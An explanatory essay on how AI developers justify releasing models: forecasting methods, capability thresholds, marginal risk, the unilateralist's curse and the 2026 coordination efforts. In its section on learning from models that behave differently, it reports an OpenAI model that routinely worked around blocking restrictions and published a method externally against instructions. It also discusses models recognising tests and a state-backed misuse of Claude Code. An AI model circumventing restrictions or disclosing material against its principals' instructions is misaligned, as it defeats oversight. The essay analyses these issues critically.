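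The market reacted quickly to the release of DeepSeek R1, but the reaction was hard to interpret. On 27 January 2025, a week after the release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value. Many investors feared that companies would need fewer of its chips if DeepSeek could train good models cheaply. Yet DeepSeek had already published its low cost estimate in December, with an earlier model. In July, Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. The January fall in Nvidia's share price was probably a poor guide to R1's lasting effect on chip demand.

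Governments also reacted within about two weeks. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and Australia banned its products from government devices. Neither measure stopped other companies from hosting the published weights themselves. DeepSeek could have foreseen that a Chinese model would arouse suspicion abroad, but it could hardly have predicted when or how each government would respond.

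In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to spy on about thirty organisations. The attackers told the model they were doing legitimate security work. They broke into a few of the organisations, and Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Developers had long expected attackers to use their models, but Anthropic was struck by how quickly the capability had developed.

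Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September because it hosted the model. It investigated for ten days, blocked the accounts and warned the organisations, though it could not recover stolen information. Some security researchers complained that the report gave too little technical detail for others to check. The case supports the claim that misuse of hosted models can be traced, at least when the developer detects it. Nobody knows how many similar attacks went unnoticed, or how many attackers used open-weight models instead.

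### Learning from models that behave differently

A developer can also learn from use without releasing a model to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model that could work for long periods without supervision. The company's earlier models had usually stopped when a restriction blocked them, but this one often looked for a way around it. Existing tests had missed the problem. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that examined whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

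OpenAI saw this as support for iterative deployment, and the small trial did reveal a problem before a wider release. But lessons from earlier models can also mislead. Someone who had watched those models give up might have concluded that the restrictions were strong, when they had held mainly because the models didn't persist.

Limited access also didn't prevent all outside effects. In one case the model had instructions to share its results only inside the company, but it posted a method for training small language models to a public site. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. No harm seems to have followed, but a dangerous method would have been just as hard to take back.

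### How well developers predict what happens

Developers would have less need to learn from a release if they could forecast its effects accurately. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a forecasting method at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had a new, unreleased model write the next answer. They counted how often it misbehaved and compared this with its behaviour after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

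For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted an increase or decrease in 84 per cent of cases. In the categories that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's usual difficult test questions, the method was right 92 per cent of the time, while predictions based on the questions were right 54 per cent of the time. The simulated conversations were also much harder to recognise as tests. A separate copy of the model that had written the answers judged nearly all the traditional tests to be tests, but only about 5 per cent of real conversations and a similar share of the simulated ones.

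Predicting exact frequencies was harder. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Overall, their forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though the forecasts did better where the rates changed most. In the worst case, they predicted a fault in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations and then found it in 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attributed most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers might be able to fix.

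Rare failures are a more basic problem. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it in a sample of one million is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

Yet if users then have 100 million conversations, it will happen about ten times. The method also depends on earlier releases, which supply the conversations. This supports gradual deployment when people will use a new model much as they used the last one. It helps less when a new model attracts different users or can do things nobody had thought to ask for.

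These forecasts concern what a model writes, not what happens to people as a result. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring the effects on people. It compared the risks that developers described in documents published with their models on Hugging Face against risks in the research literature and 869 incidents in a public database, most of which came from news reports. The table shows some of the shares.

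| Kind of harm | Developers' warnings | Researchers' warnings | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, including fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

If the incidents are a fair guide, developers paid too little attention to malicious use. Rao and colleagues think such harms are hard to anticipate because they depend on how people behave. Developers wrote more about bias and technical faults, which together account for about half the incidents, so many of their concerns were justified. But in about 85 per cent of the 64,116 documents with a section on risks, that section contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged.

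The comparison cannot show whether a particular developer foresaw the harm its model did. News reports also favour sudden events with identifiable victims. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers' greater concern with social harms may be forward-looking, since such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) also warns of reporting bias, but treats reported incidents as useful evidence, as aviation investigators do.

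Some harms depend on who uses a product and where. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, examined 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. They found that most lists of AI harms lack evidence specific to children and include too little on harm to children's development. They recommend measures outside the model, such as age checks, proof of consent from people shown in generated images, and audits for developmental harm. A developer that tests only the model's answers would miss some of the problems these measures address.

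### Slow effects and hurried rivals

Gradual deployment works best for problems like GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI noticed within days and reversed. AI developers learn much less from it about slow effects, such as programmers losing the ability to check code. A company may see programmers asking its model for more help, but it can't see whether they could still manage without the model.

A developer could learn about some slow effects by starting measurements before it releases a model. It could pay independent researchers to test the same programmers every year, including some who use no AI at work. The tests wouldn't settle how the model had affected society, but they might reveal a decline in a skill while older programmers could still teach it. Without a measurement from before the release, researchers might not be able to tell whether the skill had declined.

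A release also changes the conditions under which people learn from it. After ChatGPT's success, Google hurried to produce its own chatbot and announced it in February 2023. ChatGPT's release gave society an early look at the technology, but it also brought more of the technology sooner. OpenAI had foreseen this kind of effect and said it might change its deployment plans if it was accelerating an unsafe race.

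Whether an early release gives society more time to adapt depends on how strongly rivals react. Suppose that without the release, much more powerful models would arrive in four years, and governments working only from reports and demonstrations would prepare at half speed, completing two years' worth of preparation by then. With the release, governments prepare at full speed but rivals hurry, so society is better prepared only if the powerful models still take more than two years to arrive. Nobody has measured how much a release speeds up governments or rivals, so a developer should not assume that releasing early gives people more time.

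### An experiment on people who did not agree to it

A developer that releases a model to find out what it does is experimenting on the public. Medical researchers normally need informed consent from the people they experiment on. Chatbot users at least choose to use the model, though few can know what they are risking. Patients in a hospital that criminals attack with the model made no such choice, and neither did people whose faces appear in sexual images made with it.

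Defenders of gradual deployment reply that withholding a model teaches nothing about how people would use it. They can add that no important technology has had everyone's consent, and that nobody could release anything if each person had a veto. OpenAI also wrote in 2023 that everyone affected should have a significant say in how AI develops.

The reply is right that individual consent from everyone is impossible, but it overlooks other ways to learn. Staff can use a model internally, and partners can test it under an agreement, as they did with GPT-2. Some users will also volunteer. To build WildChat, a public collection of conversations, researchers gave free access to ChatGPT to people who explicitly agreed to have their anonymised conversations published. When Williams and colleagues used these conversations in place of recent private ones, their forecasts were less accurate but still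 useful, wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average instead of 1.75.

The developer in the running example could run a randomized trial. Suppose 200 hospitals volunteer, and it gives a random half of them access first. Three months later, 30 of those 100 still have a serious unrepaired flaw, compared with 45 of the other 100. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, so the developer would have good evidence that the model helps hospitals. Most releases provide weaker evidence, because a developer that gives everyone access at once has no comparison group. The trial would not show what intruders would do with open weights.

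The philosopher Ibo van de Poel has proposed conditions for experiments with new technology when individual consent is not feasible. Among other things, the experimenters should have no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, and they should limit the risks, expand in deliberate steps, and be willing to stop. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment, and the people it affects should be able to influence it. Staged hosted access can meet the practical conditions if the developer uses the time between steps, but publishing the weights immediately cannot, because nobody can stop the experiment afterwards.

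The conditions about approval are harder to meet, since developers usually decide for themselves when to widen access. A developer could show a panel of hospital staff, patients and security experts the results of each stage and give them the power to delay the next one. The panel could not represent everyone the model might affect, and people not yet born could have no say. But its members would have less reason than the developer to treat unclear results as permission to continue.

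## Other reasons developers give: test results, benefits and rivals

Besides pointing to what they will learn from a release, developers usually say that the model passed its safety tests, that people would suffer if they had to wait for it, or that a rival would soon release something similar. Any of these can be a good reason, but a safety test covers only the harms its designers had in mind, and the other two depend on forecasts of what people would do without the release.

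### How a test result becomes a decision

Large developers now set capability thresholds, which state in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release with ordinary safeguards. To set one, a developer picks a harm, such as an attack that closes several hospitals, and describes the abilities that would let a model make that harm much more likely. The developer then tests the model. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add stronger safeguards or hold the model back, and if it doesn't, the developer may release it with ordinary safeguards.

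Suppose the threshold in the running example is the ability to break into a copy of a hospital's network without human help, and the model succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts. The ability is a matter of degree, but the threshold requires a yes or a no, so somebody has to decide whether 15 per cent counts. The people who decide usually work for the company that wants to release the model.

Developers report such tests in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September, refers to two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns making new ones. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and released it with the same extra biological safeguards as Fable 5.

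For CB-2, Anthropic relied on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, an earlier model it had judged to be below the threshold. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and still had several of the weaknesses behind the judgement. In cybersecurity, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every test in the system card. In response, Anthropic temporarily set its filters to block more than usual, but it still released the model. As with Fable 5.2, most cybersecurity tasks go to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

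Outsiders checked only part of this. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, had ten working days to test whether Opus 5.5 could dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not try to verify whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. This limited test is better than none, but it does not confirm Anthropic's conclusions about weapons.

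Developers can also move their thresholds. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, criticises Anthropic's change to its threshold for new weapons. A model used to cross the threshold if it could significantly help people trying to make such weapons. Now it must be able to replace the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists, which is harder. Anthropic called this a clarification in the system card, but thezvi calls it a weakening. A developer may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more about a danger. But if it does so when its models are getting close to the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or just wants to release the model, so somebody independent should approve the change.

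### Testing what an attacker could make of a model

Tests of a finished model are a poor guide to the risk of open weights, because users can train the safeguards away. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

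The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused. They then trained it further in biology, with access to the web, and in hacking into practice computer systems. Overall, the altered model did worse than o3, another OpenAI model, which was below the "High" threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

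OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and agreed that the model had not reached "High" in either field. OpenAI also found that on most of its biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model would add very little risk, and their results contributed to the decision to release it.

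This is much better evidence than a count of refusals. The researchers also gave the rival open models no such extra training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. But their worst case was limited to what OpenAI could produce with the methods of mid-2025, and people still have the weights and can apply methods developed later.

### A trial with 153 novices

Tests like these measure a model's own abilities, but the thresholds concern what people can do with its help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience tried five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had internet access, and a random half also had leading models with the safety filters switched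 off.

Of the people with models, 5.2 per cent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The models may still have helped a little. Among people with models, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and people with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers estimated that people with a model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62.

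The trial shows that a model's success on written biology questions can overstate how much it helps a beginner in a laboratory. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model. But so few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If someone had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely, learning only that the result was not statistically significant should lower their probability of a doubling from 50 to about 40 per cent.

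Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them keep changing. Their trial is a reason to doubt that mid-2025 models gave novices the skills of virologists. It provides little evidence about experts, or about the models developers were releasing at the end of 2026.

### Harms without a test

All these tests were for harms that somebody had already described. Wallace and colleagues tested the model on biology and cybersecurity but left out self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's framework, because they thought the model was far below the threshold. The framework's categories don't include programmers losing the ability to check code, or hospitals coming to depend on one supplier.

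Suppose a developer estimates a 5 per cent chance that its release leads to a disaster, with 3 points coming from dangers it can test for and 2 from everything else. Even if the model passes a perfect test, the chance falls only to about 2 per cent. The developer also has no evidence for the 2 points. If it forgets that they are a guess, or leaves them out, it will treat a model that passed every test as risk-free.

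Anthropic acknowledges that its conclusions depend on having thought of the right dangers. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Part of that argument is the claim that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning roughly that the company has considered the important ways this could happen. This claim is the hardest to test, because the company cannot tell from its list of dangers whether one is missing.

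Developers do add tests after accidents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions new tests with impossible tasks and with scenarios based on real incidents. These will help catch repeats, but developers write a test based on an incident only after someone has suffered it.

A developer can still reasonably give tests a lot of weight, since some of the harms it can describe are also the worst anyone has thought of. It would be foolish not to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons just because that test cannot measure a slow loss of skill. But a good result shows only that the developer has dealt with the dangers it tested for.

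### What delay costs

Developers also argue that people die when a useful technology is delayed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, though he also thinks building it too fast would be reckless.

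The cost of a delay can be written as:

cost = D × s × B

Here D is the length of the delay in years, s is the share of the delay that reaches the people who would benefit, and B is the benefit per year. Suppose AI will one day lead to treatments that save a million lives a year. If the whole field stopped for a year and the treatments came six months later as a result, the cost would be 1 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 lives. If only one developer stopped and its rivals carried on, the treatments might come a week later, which would still cost about 19,000 lives. (All these figures are invented.)

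Saving these lives is also a long-run effect. Whether the model leads to a cure depends on later models, medical trials, investors and regulators, none of which the developer controls. A developer that counts the cure therefore has to count harms that are just as distant and have equally complicated causes. Suppose the same year's delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people by a tenth of a percentage point. Waiting would then save a million lives on average, twice as many as it would lose. If the delay lowered the chance by only a fiftieth of a point, it would save 200,000 lives on average, fewer than it would lose. Nobody has evidence that could show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

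The developer could leave out distant effects on both sides and compare only the first year or two, when hospitals repair flaws and intruders exploit them. It could also count distant effects on both sides and admit that the result is unclear. But it is not entitled to count the cures and dismiss the catastrophe as speculation. Medicine has a long record of turning new tools into cures, whereas no AI system has caused a global catastrophe, which is some reason to trust the benefits more. However, new tools have also given a few people power over many others, so the historical record contains evidence for both sides.

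Amodei cites the long-run harms of loss of control over AI, terrorism and economic disruption to argue for a slower pace. But he is more confident than his evidence allows that developers can keep the harms small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster, and says that people can make the risks very small with the right choices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei never explains why he believes this, or how Anthropic would find out if it were false.

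Amodei also thinks the value of a delay depends on what developers do with it. He sees little sense in the 2023 calls to slow down, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, a developer that delays a release should be able to name the work it will finish in the meantime.

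### What a release adds

A developer may accept that its model is dangerous and still argue that releasing it changes little, because intruders have similar models already or soon will. The relevant quantity is the marginal risk, the difference between two probabilities:

marginal risk = P(harm if the developer releases) − P(harm if it does not)

If intruders could attack hospitals just as well without the model, releasing it adds no marginal risk, however dangerous the model looks by itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best models by about four months. A developer with a leading model could infer that intruders will have an equivalent within about four months even if it doesn't release its own.

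But four months can matter. Suppose intruders have a 2 per cent chance each month of bringing down a group of hospitals once they have such a model, and no chance before then. If the developer publishes now, the chance of at least one such attack within a year is 1 − 0.98^12, or 21.5 per cent. The table shows what happens if it doesn't publish.

| If the developer does not publish | Chance of an attack within a year | Marginal risk of publishing now |
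|---|---|---|
| A rival publishes the same day | 21.5% | 0 |
| A rival publishes after four months | 14.9% | 6.6 points |
| A rival needs six months, because it has no published model to learn from | 11.4% | 10.1 points |
| A rival publishes after four months, and hospitals use the time to halve the monthly risk | 7.7% | 13.8 points |

The largest figure is for the case where hospitals use the four-month delay to prepare, which they could do if the developer gave them hosted access during that time. Epoch's estimate is also an average over many abilities, so the developer can't use it to predict how soon somebody will match its model at finding flaws in hospital software.

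In the third row, the developer's own choice affects how fast its rivals move. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Rivals can study a new model, see what customers want, or train their own systems on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic added a safeguard against large-scale distillation to Opus 5.5. The four-month gap may be short partly because leading developers keep releasing models, so a developer can't assume the gap would be the same without its own releases.

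The argument that a rival will release a similar model anyway also weakens the argument that delay deprives people of benefits. If a rival will publish an equally good model in four months, hospitals lose only four months of benefit when the developer waits. A developer is inconsistent if it takes the rival's release into account when discussing harm but ignores it when estimating how many lives its own model would save.

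Small marginal risks can also add up. Suppose ten developers publish one after another, and each release raises the risk by 1 per cent of its previous level. Each developer can truthfully say that it added almost nothing to what people could already do, but together they have raised the risk by more than 10 per cent (1.01^10 ≈ 1.105). After fifty such releases the risk would be 64 per cent higher. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open models of mid-2025, and the next developer could include gpt-oss in its own baseline. Developers could avoid this by also comparing each release with what was available on a fixed date, and by asking how much their releases add in total.

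### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer judges honestly, having many developers makes a bad release more likely. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several well-meaning people can bring about an action's effects by acting alone. Whoever acts will tend to be the person who most overestimates how good the action is.

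Suppose publishing a certain kind of model would do 1 unit of harm. Five developers each estimate its value, with random errors whose typical size (standard deviation) is also 1. Each developer then has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly estimating that publication would do good. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five publishes is:

1 − 0.84^5 ≈ 58%

The chance would be 29 per cent with two developers and 83 per cent with ten. None of the developers in the example is greedy or careless, but four cautious developers cannot undo the fifth's mistake once the weights are public.

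In practice, developers read the same research and use some of the same tests, so they are often wrong together. If their errors were identical, the chance would be 16 per cent however many developers there were. The true figure for five developers is probably between 16 and 58 per cent.

Each developer could correct for the curse by requiring stronger evidence before publishing. If all five published only when their estimates were above 0.82 instead of above 0, each would wrongly publish the harmful model 3.4 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one did would fall back to 16 per cent. A model whose publication was really worth +1 would still have about a 99 per cent chance of being published by at least one of the five.

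This works only if every developer adopts the stricter standard. If one does so alone, the chance that somebody publishes the harmful model falls only from 58 to 52 per cent, and that developer gives up about a third of the good releases it would otherwise have made. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should lean towards what the group as a whole would decide. A developer that wants to publish should therefore ask why capable rivals with similar models have not, and treat their restraint as evidence against publishing. But the rivals may be holding back because they sell access to their models and would lose that income by publishing. Deferring to the group would then protect their profits without making anyone safer.

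### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' safety policies now take rivals into account. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

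The reasoning is about marginal risk. If attackers can already use a rival's unprotected model, strict filters on OpenAI's model inconvenience honest users and stop few attacks. The objection is that several developers could have such a clause. Suppose safeguards are scored out of 100, two developers are at 80, and a third releases a similar model at 20. The first two could both drop to 30 and still truthfully say that they were more protective than the third, so the least careful company would have set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to check the effect on overall risk guards against this only if the check includes how rivals will react to OpenAI's change.

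Anthropic went further with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In June, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Anthropic argued that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause. A pause by one company, it argued, would change who was in front without creating the missing wider public deliberation.

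The numbers for a lone cautious developer in the previous example support this argument. But a promise to pause only with a significant lead applies mainly when a developer has least to lose by pausing. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei describes leading American companies as "rarely more than a few months apart". If a significant lead means more than that, the condition will seldom be met. Critics can also say that a firm promise is valuable apart from its direct effect, because it shows rivals and lawmakers that a company can make a real sacrifice. Anthropic gives this as a reason for its own existence. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which other companies copy responsible practices because those practices attract employees and customers.

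### Coordination in late 2026

If caution works much better when everyone adopts it, developers have a reason to act together. In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group might do. He feared that such a group could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

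Evaluators come first because a company that slows down needs to know whether its rivals are doing the same. Anthropic committed to that step without waiting for others. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

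The second step is harder, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the idea. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

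Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slower pace. A leading company may benefit from a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position. That does not make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason to let someone other than the leading companies decide the pace.

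On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of its models during training and use;
- a team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

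The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single method of testing, so two companies could pass their audits while applying quite different standards. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a new government group called the Super Intelligence Force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all publish capable open weights, are not signatories. The accord could make its members more careful, but it cannot remove the unilateralist's curse while developers outside it can publish.

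Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting progress. The clearest change came on 30 November, when he announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. He said the delay was meant to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, and that no security incident had forced it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety work and more than 100 others were due to join them.

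The delay is evidence against the claim that a company with close rivals can never wait. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Anthropic's share price rose about 9 per cent that day, though the rise may have had other causes. But six weeks is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei also proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try waiting 14 days. A company can reasonably accept a longer wait when its rivals have to wait too, so the difference between the two periods gives some idea of how much competition discourages caution. Amodei's proposals would also let authorities stop a company from training or deploying a model if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. He argued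 that voluntary commitments are not enough, because a single company that abandons them can endanger the public.

Some critics think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The blogger thezvi wants him to say whether he would still oppose one if every country and company took part. If he would support a pause on those terms, his objection is mainly about rivals, and a treaty that inspectors could verify might resolve it. Otherwise, he objects because of AI's benefits and his confidence that developers can build it safely.

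Evaluators have started work at Anthropic, but thezvi reports that the companies are not giving them the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who cannot see how a company trains its models will find it hard to assure a rival that the company has slowed down.
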